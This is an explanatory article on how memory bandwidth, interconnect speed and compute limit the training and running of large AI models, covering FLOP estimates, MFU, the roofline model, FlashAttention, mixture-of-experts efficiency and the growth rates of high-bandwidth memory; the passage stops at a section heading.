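# Memory bandwidth, interconnect speed and compute as limits on scaling AI

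## How large models are trained and run on many chips

Memory bandwidth, interconnect speed and compute are the main hardware limits on how large an AI model a developer can train and how fast the finished model can run. Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform. Memory bandwidth is how many bytes per second a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. The interconnect carries data between chips within a rack, across a cluster or between sites. Today's AI chips can often calculate faster than data reaches them, so buying more compute does not always get more work done, and forecasts that assume it does may be wrong.

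### Weights, tokens and the training step

A large language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure for multiplying by them. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token becomes a row of several thousand numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Most of the work in a layer is matrix multiplication, in which the row is multiplied by a grid of weights. To produce each output number, the chip multiplies each number in the row by the corresponding weight in one column of the grid and adds up the results. For a row of 8,192 numbers and a grid of 8,192 by 8,192, this takes 67 million multiplications and about as many additions. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation (FLOP), so processing one token with one grid takes about 134 million FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these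 operations a chip performs per second.

Training sets the values of a model's weights. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of tokens, often millions of them, through the model's layers to predict each next token. The loss measures how wrong those predictions were. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight, meaning how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Finally, the weight update shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch.

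If a developer splits one batch across a thousand chips, each chip has gradients only for its own share of the tokens. The next forward pass needs the updated weights, so the chips must combine their gradients before it can begin. Even the simplest way of using many chips therefore sends data over the links between them at every step.

### Six FLOP per parameter per token

The arithmetic in a training run is easy to estimate. Farhadi and Pratt (2026), in a university lecture on the difficulty of scaling, count the operations for one weight and one item in the batch. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies an input by the weight and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes 4 FLOP because it needs two calculations of the same size, one to find the gradient for the weight and one to carry the gradient back to the previous layer. The total is 6 FLOP per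 weight for each item in the batch.

The same count works for whole matrices. As *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, an online guide, sets it out, take N tokens and a grid of P by M weights. The forward multiplication costs 2NPM FLOP, each of the two backward ones costs another 2NPM, and the total is 6NPM. Since PM is just the number of weights in the grid, adding up all the grids in the model gives:

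training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This is an approximation for dense models, in which every token uses every weight. It ignores the weight update, which adds little to the total because it takes only a few operations per weight per step, however many tokens are in the batch. It also ignores part of attention, the operation in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. This omission can matter because the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes that compute as negligible for short prompts but dominant once texts reach tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

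Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and by six gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The research group EleutherAI sets this total equal to the number of GPUs times the FLOP/s each one achieves times the length of the run in seconds. (GPUs, originally graphics processors, are the most common AI chips.) NVIDIA rates its current Rubin GPU at 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the 16-bit numbers common in training. If the run achieves 40% of that, a plausible share for a well-tuned job, one GPU would need about 125 years, and 1,008 GPUs in fourteen racks of 72 would need about 45 days.

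That 40% is the model FLOP utilisation, or MFU:

MFU = FLOP the model requires ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds)

The numerator of model FLOPs utilization (MFU) includes only calculations the model requires. A chip lowers MFU when it waits for data or repeats a calculation because there was no room to store the result. At 20% MFU, the same 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP run takes 90 days on the same chips.

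MFU also depends on which peak rate is the denominator. Rubin's peak for 8-bit numbers is 17.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, more than four times its 16-bit peak, so the run would finish in about ten days if MFU stayed at 40%. But 40% would be harder to sustain. Halving the length of the numbers halves the bytes to move, while the arithmetic gets 4.4 times faster, so the memory has to deliver data more than twice as fast to keep up.

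### Where the data sits

A chip's arithmetic units store almost no data, so the numbers they use have to come from memory, and the farther away that memory is, the longer the numbers take to arrive.

The memories closest to a GPU's processors are on the chip itself, and they are small. NVIDIA says each Rubin GPU has 224 separate processors. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) gives each processor's shared memory as 228 KiB by default and up to 328 KiB in a special mode, or at most about 75 MB for the whole chip. The 8,192-by-8,192 grid from earlier would not fit, since it needs 134 MB at two bytes per weight. The processors also share a cache, which is 126 MB on the previous-generation GB200, according to NVIDIA's *Tuning CUDA Applications for Blackwell GPU Architecture*. A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits needs 140 GB, so on-chip memory can hold only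 the parts being worked on, and the full model has to be stored elsewhere.

It is mostly stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the GPU. The next level out is the ordinary memory of the CPU, the general-purpose processor that manages the GPUs. In this system, two GPUs share one CPU. The level after that is the other GPUs in the rack, which NVIDIA connects with fast links called NVLink. The group of chips on the fastest links is called the scale-up domain, and here it includes all 72 GPUs. A slower network connects the rack to other racks, and long-distance fibre connects it to other sites.

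The table follows one system outward, the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack that NVIDIA now has in full production.

| Where the data sits | Capacity | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| On the GPU itself | About 75 MB of shared memory, plus caches | At least twice HBM speed on the previous generation |
| HBM beside the GPU | 288 GB per GPU | 19.2 TB/s per GPU |
| CPU memory | Up to 1.5 TB for each pair of GPUs | 1.8 TB/s for each pair |
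| Other GPUs in the rack | 20.7 TB of HBM per rack | 3 TB/s per GPU |
| Other racks on the site | About 12 PB of HBM for 40,000 GPUs | 0.45 TB/s per GPU |
| Other sites | Whatever the developer has there | Set by the fibre between sites |

The on-chip entry is based on a measurement of an older chip, the B200. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports a read bandwidth of 16 TB/s for one of the B200's on-chip memories. Even if that is the total for the whole chip, it is about twice the bandwidth of the B200's HBM. The Rubin figures are NVIDIA's current specifications, which are lower than the peaks NVIDIA described in July 2026 (22 TB/s for HBM and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink).

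NVIDIA's network bandwidth figure combines traffic in both directions, as its NVLink figures usually do, so data moving one way gets half the stated bandwidth. A Rubin GPU can read the 140 GB of a 70-billion-parameter model from its own HBM in about 7 milliseconds. At the one-way rates, getting the same data from elsewhere in the rack takes about 93 milliseconds, and getting it from another rack takes more than 600. With gaps this large, where a developer puts each piece of a model can matter as much as how many chips the developer has.

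A single chip would take far too long to train a large model, as the 125-year figure shows, and often has too little memory to run a finished one. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that the weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, take up about 1,490 GB even at 4.25 bits each. That is more than five Rubin GPUs can hold, before counting anything else the model must store. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* covers four ways of splitting a model over chips (data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism), all of which require sending data over the links between chips.

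### Mixture of experts, prefill and decode

Many large models now use a mixture of experts (MoE) rather than a dense design. In an MoE model, some layers contain many parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing step picks a few of them for each token. Patel and Singh list Mistral's Mixtral 8×7B at 46.7 billion parameters, of which each token uses 12.9 billion. The 6-FLOP rule applies to the parameters in use, so training takes about 77 billion FLOP per token, compared with 280 billion for a dense model of the same total size.

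Using only some experts for each token reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required. The next token may need different experts, so all 46.7 billion weights must stay loaded, which takes 93 GB at 16 bits per weight. If the experts are on different chips, tokens must also be sent between chips. An MoE model therefore does less arithmetic for each byte it stores, and needs more memory and interconnect capacity relative to its compute.

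Running a trained model, called inference, needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 140 billion FLOP per token for Llama 3 70B. The model first processes the whole prompt at once, which is called prefill. It then generates the answer one token at a time, which is called decode, because each new token depends on the one before. During decode, the model reuses stored results from earlier tokens, called the KV cache, to avoid reprocessing the text.

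Processing a thousand-token prompt (prefill) takes roughly the same number of FLOP as generating a thousand-token answer (decode), so a FLOP count alone does not distinguish the two phases. But prefill can process the whole prompt in one pass, using each weight a thousand times after fetching it from memory once, while decode makes about a thousand passes and fetches the weights again each time. Patel and Singh therefore class prefill as compute-bound, or limited by the speed of arithmetic, and decode as memory-bound, or limited by the speed of moving data. NVIDIA also classes decode as memory-bound.

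### What "compute" can mean

People use "compute" to mean at least four quantities, and arguments about scaling go wrong when someone switches from one meaning to another. Each quantity has a different value for the Llama-sized run on 1,008 Rubin GPUs.

Its peak rate is 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is what the hardware could do if data always arrived on time. The peak depends on the number format. NVIDIA rates a single Rubin GPU at 2 × 10^15 to 50 × 10^15 FLOP/s across AI formats, so a peak quoted without its format could be off by a factor of 25. The highest rating is a "sparse" one, which assumes the chip can skip some of the values.

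The total computation is 6.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), and it would be the same on slower chips running for longer.

The number of chips, 1,008, is a poor measure of computing power unless one knows which chips they are. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports that the price of NVIDIA's flagship rose from $5,700 for the P100 in 2016 to $34,000 for the H100 in 2022, while computation per dollar rose seventeenfold. Together, these increases mean that one H100 does the work of about a hundred P100s. The mix of chips can also change within months. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, rose by about 65% in units between the second and third quarters of 2026 but doubled in computing power.

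The run costs about $3.9 million. It takes 1.09 million GPU-hours, and Ibarra and colleagues put the full cost of owning and powering a Rubin GPU at $3.57 an hour. This excludes staff, failed attempts and the smaller experiments before a big run. If the MFU fell from 40% to 20%, the cost would double, even though the peak rate, the chip count and the FLOP used stayed the same.

### Training FLOP as a measure of scale

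Forecasters mostly use the FLOP spent in training as their measure. Anyone who knows a model's parameter count and number of training tokens can work it out, without knowing which chips the developer used or what it paid for them. It also allows comparison across years, because a FLOP in 2020 and a FLOP in 2026 are much the same operation (setting aside the move to shorter number formats), while chips and prices have changed greatly. In experiments on hundreds of models of different sizes, performance improved in a regular way as training FLOP grew, provided the developer balanced parameters against tokens. Several governments now also attach legal duties to models above a set amount of training compute.

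Forecasts of training FLOP usually start from how many chips the industry will make, how fast each will be, and how much money will be spent on them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is right to keep total chips sold separate from the training compute of individual models, because converting one to the other requires an assumption about model FLOP utilisation (MFU). Ten times the peak FLOP/s yields ten times the training FLOP in the same number of days if MFU holds steady as clusters grow, but less if MFU falls, because some of the added capacity sits idle.

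Peak arithmetic speed may be an unreliable guide to how well hardware handles large models. In *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) conclude from a survey of the field that it is rarely the limiting factor by itself, and that moving data often dominates. Patel and Singh call memory the decisive constraint on language models. However, their case relies heavily on decode, and they acknowledge that prefill is compute-bound, so extending it to training would take more argument. Useful capacity can also grow faster than FLOP/s alone would suggest. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026, using an index that includes memory and communication between chips, that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic.

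Engineers say a job is in "strong scaling" when adding chips speeds it up in proportion, so that twice as many chips finish it in half the time. Every job eventually stops scaling this way, because each chip's share of the arithmetic keeps shrinking while some of the waiting and communication does not. Forecasts depend on where this happens in training and in inference, because that is where adding arithmetic capacity stops adding useful work.

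## Arithmetic intensity: when memory speed sets the pace

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a computation performs for each byte it moves between the chip and its HBM. A computation with low intensity is memory-bound, meaning the chip has to wait for data, while one with high intensity is compute-bound, meaning it is limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic.

In 2009, Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline*, proposed a simple model for finding the dividing line:

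attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The roofline gets its name from its graph, where attainable speed rises in a straight line with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. The corner is at an intensity equal to peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth, and only computations with at least that intensity can reach the peak. Williams and colleagues compared two AMD processors with the same peak memory bandwidth. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic speed, which moved the corner from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. The extra arithmetic speed therefore could not make a program with an intensity of 1 run faster.

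### How large a matrix has to be

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how many operations NVIDIA's H100 can perform for each byte its memory delivers. At 8-bit precision, the chip can perform 10^15 multiply-accumulates (MACs) per second, each counted as 2 FLOP. Its HBM delivers 3.35 TB/s. Dividing the first rate by the second gives about 299 MACs, or 597 FLOP, per byte.

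Multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix takes M × K × N MAC. At one byte per number, the chip has to read MK + KN bytes and write MN bytes, assuming that nothing crosses twice. So:

MAC per byte = MKN ÷ (MK + KN + MN) = 1 ÷ (1/M + 1/N + 1/K)

For square matrices, the arithmetic intensity in MAC per byte is a third of the side length, so the H100 needs sides of about 896 to reach its peak speed. At that size, the arithmetic and the transfers each take about 0.72 microseconds. With sides of 300, the intensity is 100 MAC per byte, and the chip can reach no more than a third of its peak. Larger matrices have higher intensity because the arithmetic grows with the cube of the side length, while the data grows with the square.

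The matrices need not be square, but the smallest of the three dimensions has the most effect on arithmetic intensity. With the 8,192-by-8,192 grid of weights from the previous section, an H100 needs a batch of only about 320 tokens for the arithmetic to take as long as moving the data to and from memory.

The same calculation for Rubin, using NVIDIA's current specifications, shows how much the answer depends on the number format:

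| Chip and format | Peak FLOP/s | HBM bandwidth | FLOP per byte needed | Side of a square matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 3.35 TB/s | 597 | 896 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 19.2 TB/s | 208 | 625 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17.5 × 10^15 | 19.2 TB/s | 911 | 1,367 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35 × 10^15 | 19.2 TB/s | 1,823 | 1,367 |

At 8 bits, Rubin has 8.75 times the arithmetic of an H100 but only 5.7 times the bandwidth, so it needs matrices about one and a half times as wide. At the 22 TB/s that Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* in January 2026, sides of about 1,190 would have been enough. Moving from 8 bits to 4 leaves the required side unchanged, because the arithmetic doubles and the bytes halve. (This assumes that the chip also writes its results in 4 bits, which is optimistic.)

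These sizes are minimums, and real chips need more. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) found that a 16-bit matrix multiplication on AMD's MI300X needed roughly 200 billion FLOP to reach the best speed, which corresponds to square matrices with sides of about 4,600. This is partly because a GPU divides each multiplication into pieces for its many processors. If a chip has 148 processors and the job has 149 equal pieces, the last piece runs alone and the job takes twice as long as it would with 148 pieces.

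*MLSYS·IM* (Reddi, 2026) accounts for such losses by multiplying the chip's peak by a single efficiency factor, and matches published measurements to within 7%. But that factor has to be measured. The roofline is better at showing which limit applies than at predicting the speed a developer will get.

### Which parts of a training step are memory-bound

Matrix multiplications account for nearly all the FLOP in a training step, but the model performs several smaller operations between them. Normalisation rescales each token's row of numbers to a standard range. An activation function changes each number separately; the simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A residual addition adds a layer's output to its input. The step ends with the weight update.

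The table gives intensities at 16 bits from NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* and *Tensor Core Performance*. Their example is the older V100, which needs 139 FLOP per byte to reach its peak. The last row is a simple count for AdamW, a common update rule. For each weight, AdamW reads four 32-bit numbers and writes three (28 bytes), and does about a dozen operations.

| Operation | FLOP per byte | Limit |
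|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens times a 1,024-by-4,096 grid | 315 | Arithmetic |
| 1 token times the same grid | 1 | Memory |
| Layer normalisation | Under 10 | Memory |
| ReLU | 0.25 | Memory |
| Residual addition | 0.17 | Memory |
| Weight update with AdamW | About 0.5 | Memory |

The memory-bound operations have intensities far below the threshold for being compute-bound. ReLU reads two bytes and writes two bytes for one operation, which limits it to 4.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s on Rubin, or about 0.1% of the chip's 16-bit peak. The multiplication in the first row is closer to the threshold. In 8-bit numbers, the same multiplication has an intensity of 630, below Rubin's threshold of 911, so an operation that NVIDIA's guide classes as compute-bound would be memory-bound on NVIDIA's current chip.

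An operation with low intensity can still take little time. On Rubin, multiplying 8,192 tokens by an 8,192-by-8,192 grid at 16 bits takes 275 microseconds at peak speed. A separate pass over the results to apply an activation function takes 14 microseconds, which adds 5%. At 8 bits, the multiplication takes 63 microseconds and the extra pass takes 7, which adds 11%. Every layer has several such passes, so together they can take substantial time, and faster arithmetic makes their share larger. NVIDIA warns that memory-bound layers matter most in small networks, which have no very large multiplications to dominate the running time.

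Kernel fusion removes many of these passes. A kernel is a program that the GPU runs as one unit. It loads data from HBM, computes, and writes the results back. If one kernel does the multiplication and another applies the activation function, the results make an unnecessary round trip to HBM. A fused kernel applies the function while the results are still on the chip. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes kernels in Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software, that combine the experts' multiplications with both the activation function and the conversion to shorter numbers for the next layer. Fusion saves less in training than in inference, because the GPU still has to write some intermediate results to HBM for the backward pass.

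The weight update is memory-bound too, but it happens only once per step. Updating the 70-billion-parameter model on 1,008 Rubin GPUs would mean moving about 2 TB, or 2 GB per GPU if they share the work evenly, which takes about a tenth of a millisecond. With a batch of 4 million tokens and an MFU of 40%, the whole step takes about a second.

Some newer update rules do not fit this classification. Muon, which Anthony and colleagues used, puts each weight matrix's update through five rounds of matrix multiplication. In their run, this computation and the communication it required took a noticeable part of each step's time, though the forward and backward passes still took most of the time.

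### Splitting a multiplication over more chips

When a developer adds chips, each one gets a smaller piece of every multiplication, and smaller pieces have lower intensity. If two chips share a multiplication by taking half of the tokens each, each does half the arithmetic but still has to read all the weights. Together they move more bytes for the same number of operations.

With a batch of 4 million tokens and 1,008 GPUs, each GPU gets about 4,000 tokens. For an 8,192-by-8,192 grid at 8 bits, the intensity is about 4,000 FLOP per byte, more than four times what Rubin needs. If the developer moves to 100,000 GPUs with the same batch, each gets 40 tokens and the intensity drops to 79, which limits the chips to no more than 9% of their peak speed.

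Splitting the weights as well as the tokens reduces memory traffic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that, for a given amount of arithmetic per chip, this traffic is lowest when each chip's piece of the matrix multiplication is a cube, with M, N and K equal. On 100,000 GPUs each dimension would be about 1,390, just above the 1,367 that Rubin needs at 8 bits. Even the best split leaves almost no margin, and it adds traffic between chips.

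Other ways of dividing the work have the same problem. In pipeline parallelism, where different chips hold different layers, the developer cuts the batch into microbatches so that later chips do not sit idle, but the chips must then reread their weights for every microbatch. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert processes only some of the tokens. The remedy in each case is a larger batch or a wider model, but developers can increase either only so far.

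### Attention without the score matrix

For years, attention was the main part of a language model that spent a lot of time on memory-bound work. For each token, the model computes three rows of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies each query by every key to get a score for each pair of tokens. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and each token's output is the weighted average of the values.

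This is slow when written as three separate kernels, because the GPU writes the scores to HBM, reads them back for the softmax, writes the weights, and reads those back to combine the values. Models run many such calculations, called heads, in parallel. For one head with 32,768 tokens and 128 numbers per query, a common size, the score matrix has about a billion entries and takes 2.1 GB at 16 bits per entry, while the queries, keys, values and outputs take about 8 MB each. The intensity is 64 FLOP per byte, under a third of what Rubin needs. Longer texts do not raise it, because the arithmetic and the traffic both grow with the square of the length.

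Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, found a way to get exactly the same output without ever writing the score matrix to HBM. The difficulty is the softmax. It divides each entry by a sum over the whole row, and a whole row of scores may not fit on the chip. Their solution is to build up the sum in stages:

1. The GPU loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values into on-chip memory, and computes the scores for that pair of blocks.
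2. For each row, it keeps the largest score so far, m, and a running sum of e^(score − m). It also keeps a running total of the values, each multiplied by its e^(score − m).
3. It loads the next block of keys and values. If this block contains a larger score, the GPU multiplies the old sum and the old total by e^(old m − new m), then adds the new block's contributions. If m rises from 2 to 5, for example, it multiplies them by e^(−3), or about 0.05.
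4. After the last block, it divides the total by the sum and writes the finished output to HBM.

The original version loops over the blocks in a different order, with the same result. The backward pass needs the scores again. Instead of storing them, FlashAttention keeps the row statistics and recomputes the scores from the queries and keys.

This means more arithmetic, but it took much less time on an A100. In a test on GPT-2 medium with 1,024 tokens, Dao and colleagues measured 13% more FLOP than with standard attention, but HBM traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Earlier researchers had tried to speed up attention with approximations that needed fewer FLOP, but many of those methods saved no time in practice. A FLOP count can therefore be a misleading guide to speed when the work is memory-bound. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) reports that the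 original method gave a speedup of two to four times over optimised alternatives.

If the GPU read each query, key and value from HBM just once, the intensity at 16 bits would be half the number of tokens, and attention on an H100 would become compute-bound at about 600 tokens. On real hardware, the crossover comes at much longer sequences. Anthony and colleagues, drawing on their work on the MI300X, put it at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, depending on the chip, and remark that this is higher than many practitioners expect. Re-reading keys and values for each block of queries probably explains some of the gap. ZAYA1, the model they trained, used sequences of 4,096 tokens for most of its pre-training, which is at the bottom of their range.

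### How fast attention runs now

Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) report that FlashAttention-4, the latest numbered version, reaches up to 1,613 × 10^12 FLOP/s on a B200, or 71% of the chip's 16-bit peak. This was up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's own library at the time, but newer releases of that library have adopted many of the same techniques and perform similarly.

A newer kernel improves only slightly on FlashAttention-4 for training language models. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) reports 1,787 × 10^12 FLOP/s at 32,768 tokens, against 1,583 × 10^12 for FlashAttention-4 in the same test, but this is for attention in which every token attends to every other. Language models mostly train with causal attention, in which a token attends only to earlier ones. With causal attention, the new kernel was 1.5% slower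 in the forward pass and 3.1% faster over the forward and backward passes together.

At these speeds HBM is no longer the main limit, but data movement inside the chip still is one. From the H100 to the B200, NVIDIA doubled the matrix arithmetic that each processor does per clock cycle, but did not speed up the processor's shared memory or its computation of the exponentials in the softmax. Zadouri and colleagues applied the roofline method to all three. For one 128-by-128 block of scores in the forward pass, the matrix arithmetic and the exponentials each take 1,024 cycles, and shared memory takes 768. In the backward pass, shared memory takes 3,328 cycles and the matrix arithmetic takes 2,560.

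Their remedies follow from these counts. In the forward pass, the kernel computes 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on the ordinary arithmetic units and skips most of the rescaling in step 3. In the backward pass, pairs of processors share some of their data, which cuts shared-memory time to 2,688 cycles.

Attention with shorter numbers is subject to the same on-chip limits. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reaches 3,159 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers on a B300. The B300 can do 1.5 times as much 4-bit matrix arithmetic per second as the GB200, yet at 32,768 tokens it was slightly slower (2,945 × 10^12 against 2,998 × 10^12 FLOP/s). The B300 computes exponentials twice as fast, but it has no more room to hold scores and outputs on the chip. *FLAMIA* (2026) builds on this work with 8-bit and 4-bit training kernels that also cover the backward pass.

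### Where pre-training is compute-bound

One objection is that memory bandwidth inside each chip is a problem for inference but should hardly affect forecasts of training, because large-scale pre-training consists mostly of huge matrix multiplications, FlashAttention has dealt with the worst exception, and fusion with many of the others.

This is largely right for dense models with wide layers and large batches. In the example with 1,008 GPUs, the intensity was more than four times what Rubin needs. Memory bandwidth is less likely to limit wider models, because the small operations grow in proportion to a layer's width while the multiplications grow with its square. Anthony and colleagues found that matrix multiplications took most of the time in their run too, even though their model used only 760 million parameters per token. If a well-tuned dense run gets 40% MFU, HBM bandwidth is unlikely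 to be the main reason for the missing 60%.

The objection is weaker for mixture-of-experts models. If a model routes each token to 8 of its 256 experts, each expert processes one token in 32 on average, so the batch has to be 32 times as large for an expert to process as many tokens as a dense layer would. The experts also tend to be narrow, and *SonicMoE* (2025) shows that intensity falls both when experts are smaller and when a smaller share of them is used for each token.

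*LatentMoE* (2026) gives a formula for an expert's intensity that is equivalent to the one for matrices above. Applied to Rubin at 8 bits, with 8,192 numbers per token, it gives the number of tokens each expert needs:

| Inner width of the expert | Tokens needed per expert |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | About 630 |
| 1,024 | About 910 |
| 512 | About 8,400 |

Below a width of about 483, no number of tokens is enough, because the chip spends too long moving the tokens' own data.

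Memory bandwidth can limit ordinary workloads. Anthony and colleagues tuned their expert multiplications for about 256 tokens and a 2,048 by 4,096 weight matrix. At 16 bits, this multiplication has an intensity of 216 FLOP per byte. An H100 needs 299 to reach its peak in that format, so it could reach at most 72% of it. Rubin needs 208, so the intensity is just enough for it to reach its peak.

Good software can reduce the loss. A grouped multiplication runs many experts' work in one kernel, which keeps more of the chip's processors busy. In a test with 16 experts on one B300, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) found this faster than reserving 25% spare room for every expert and computing on the empty rows too. SonicMoE's kernels cut unnecessary HBM traffic, and their advantage over existing kernels grows as the experts get smaller. But neither method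 gives an expert more tokens. If an expert has too few tokens to reach the roofline's corner, even a kernel with no overhead would fall short of the chip's peak, and the developer has to use a larger batch or wider experts.

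## High-bandwidth memory: its speed, cost and supply

To reach its peak speed at 8 bits, Rubin needs matrices about 1.5 times as wide as the H100 does. If every new chip raises that requirement, more of a model's work will become memory-bound, even with good software. Engineers call this prospect the memory wall.

### The memory wall as a claim about growth rates

*Hitting the Memory Wall* (Wulf and McKee, 1995) popularised the term "memory wall". At the time, processors were getting about 80% faster each year, while DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, was getting only about 7% faster. Because both speeds were growing exponentially at different rates, the gap between them was growing exponentially too.

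Their argument uses a formula for the average time a processor takes to reach its data:

average access time = p × cache time + (1 − p) × DRAM time

Here p is the share of accesses that find their data in the processor's cache. Suppose the cache takes one clock cycle, DRAM takes four, and 1% of accesses go to DRAM. The average is then 1.03 cycles, so the slow memory hardly matters. But as processors speed up, each trip to DRAM takes more cycles. Wulf and McKee projected an average of 1.52 cycles in 2000, 8.25 in 2005 and 98.8 in 2010. They assumed that one instruction in five uses memory, so once the average passed five cycles, memory would limit the speed of the whole program, and a faster processor would not finish it any sooner.

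The memory wall did not arrive when Wulf and McKee predicted. Processors stopped getting 80% faster each year, and TU Wien's *The Memory Wall Fallacy* argues that the main mistake was to assume that a fixed share of memory accesses must go to DRAM. Wulf and McKee had called their own prediction "probably wrong too", because every earlier forecast of the end of progress in computing had failed.

Wulf and McKee's claim was about growth rates, not about whether a particular job is memory-bound today. Decode would be memory-bound even if arithmetic and memory improved at the same rate from now on, and a large pre-training run could stay compute-bound for years while the gap between them widened. Wulf and McKee wrote about latency, the delay before data arrives, whereas people in AI now mostly use "memory wall" for bandwidth.

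Gholami, Yao and colleagues fitted growth rates to about 20 years of server hardware in *AI and Memory Wall* (2024). Peak FLOP/s grew by a factor of 3.0 every two years, DRAM bandwidth by 1.6 and interconnect bandwidth by 1.4. Over the whole period, peak FLOP/s grew about 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold. The American memory maker Micron gave similar figures at the chip design conference Hot Chips in August 2026. Micron said the arithmetic speed of AI chips was growing about threefold every two years and HBM bandwidth less than twofold, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

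### Growth at constant precision

Part of the growth in peak FLOP/s comes from using shorter numbers. Gholami and colleagues credit the move from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic with a more than tenfold increase in the hardware's computing capacity. Shorter numbers also take up fewer bytes, so comparing a new chip's 4-bit peak with an old chip's 16-bit peak exaggerates how far memory has fallen behind.

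The table compares five generations of NVIDIA chips in the same formats. The Blackwell row follows from the comparison with Rubin in *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026).

| Chip | 16-bit peak FLOP/s | HBM bandwidth | FLOP per byte, 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 0.125 × 10^15 | 0.9 TB/s | 139 | – | – |
| A100 (2020) | 0.312 × 10^15 | 1.555 TB/s | 201 | – | – |
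| H100 (2022) | 1 × 10^15 | 3.35 TB/s | 299 | 597 | – |
| Blackwell GB200 (2024) | 2.5 × 10^15 | 8 TB/s | 313 | 625 | 1,250 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4 × 10^15 | 19.2 TB/s | 208 | 911 | 1,823 |

The gap has not widened at every step, and the trend depends on the number format. At 16 bits, it widened by 44% from the V100 to the A100, by 49% from the A100 to the H100, and by only 5% with Blackwell, then shrank by a third with Rubin. Using a later A100 with faster memory, which needs only 153 FLOP per byte, makes the first increase smaller and the second larger. At 8 bits, the gap widened by 5% and then by 46%. At 4 bits, it widened by 46% from the GB200 to Rubin, but the B300, which came between them, needed about 1,875 FLOP per byte, slightly more than Rubin does.

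Over the nine years from the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit arithmetic became 32 times faster and memory bandwidth grew 21-fold. Arithmetic sped up about 2.2 times every two years and memory bandwidth about 2.0 times, so memory fell behind only slowly. But from the V100's 16-bit peak to Rubin's 4-bit peak, arithmetic became 280 times faster, or 3.5 times every two years.

For a developer who has moved to shorter numbers, the fairest comparison is probably operations per number delivered, because this ratio determines how large a matrix has to be. The V100 needs 278 operations for each 16-bit number that its memory delivers, and Rubin needs 911 for each 8-bit or 4-bit number. The gap therefore grew 3.3-fold in nine years, or about 1.3 times every two years, compared with the 1.9 times every two years implied by the rates that Gholami and colleagues report. Memory bandwidth is still falling behind compute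 in the formats that NVIDIA now designs its chips around, but more slowly than the usual figures suggest.

Another reason Rubin has a better balance between arithmetic and memory at 16 bits is that NVIDIA held back its 16-bit arithmetic. Chu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA doubled the width of the chip's matrix units only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, because it expects most training and inference to move to those formats.

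Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that from 2012 to 2022 NVIDIA's GPUs became 80 times faster at the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific computing, while their bandwidth grew 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep growing. But NVIDIA rates Rubin at 33 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 64-bit arithmetic, about half the H100's peak, and Rubin has nearly six times the H100's bandwidth. Chip designers choose how much silicon to devote to each kind of arithmetic, so past growth rates do not reliably predict the next chip's performance.

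### How HBM gets its bandwidth

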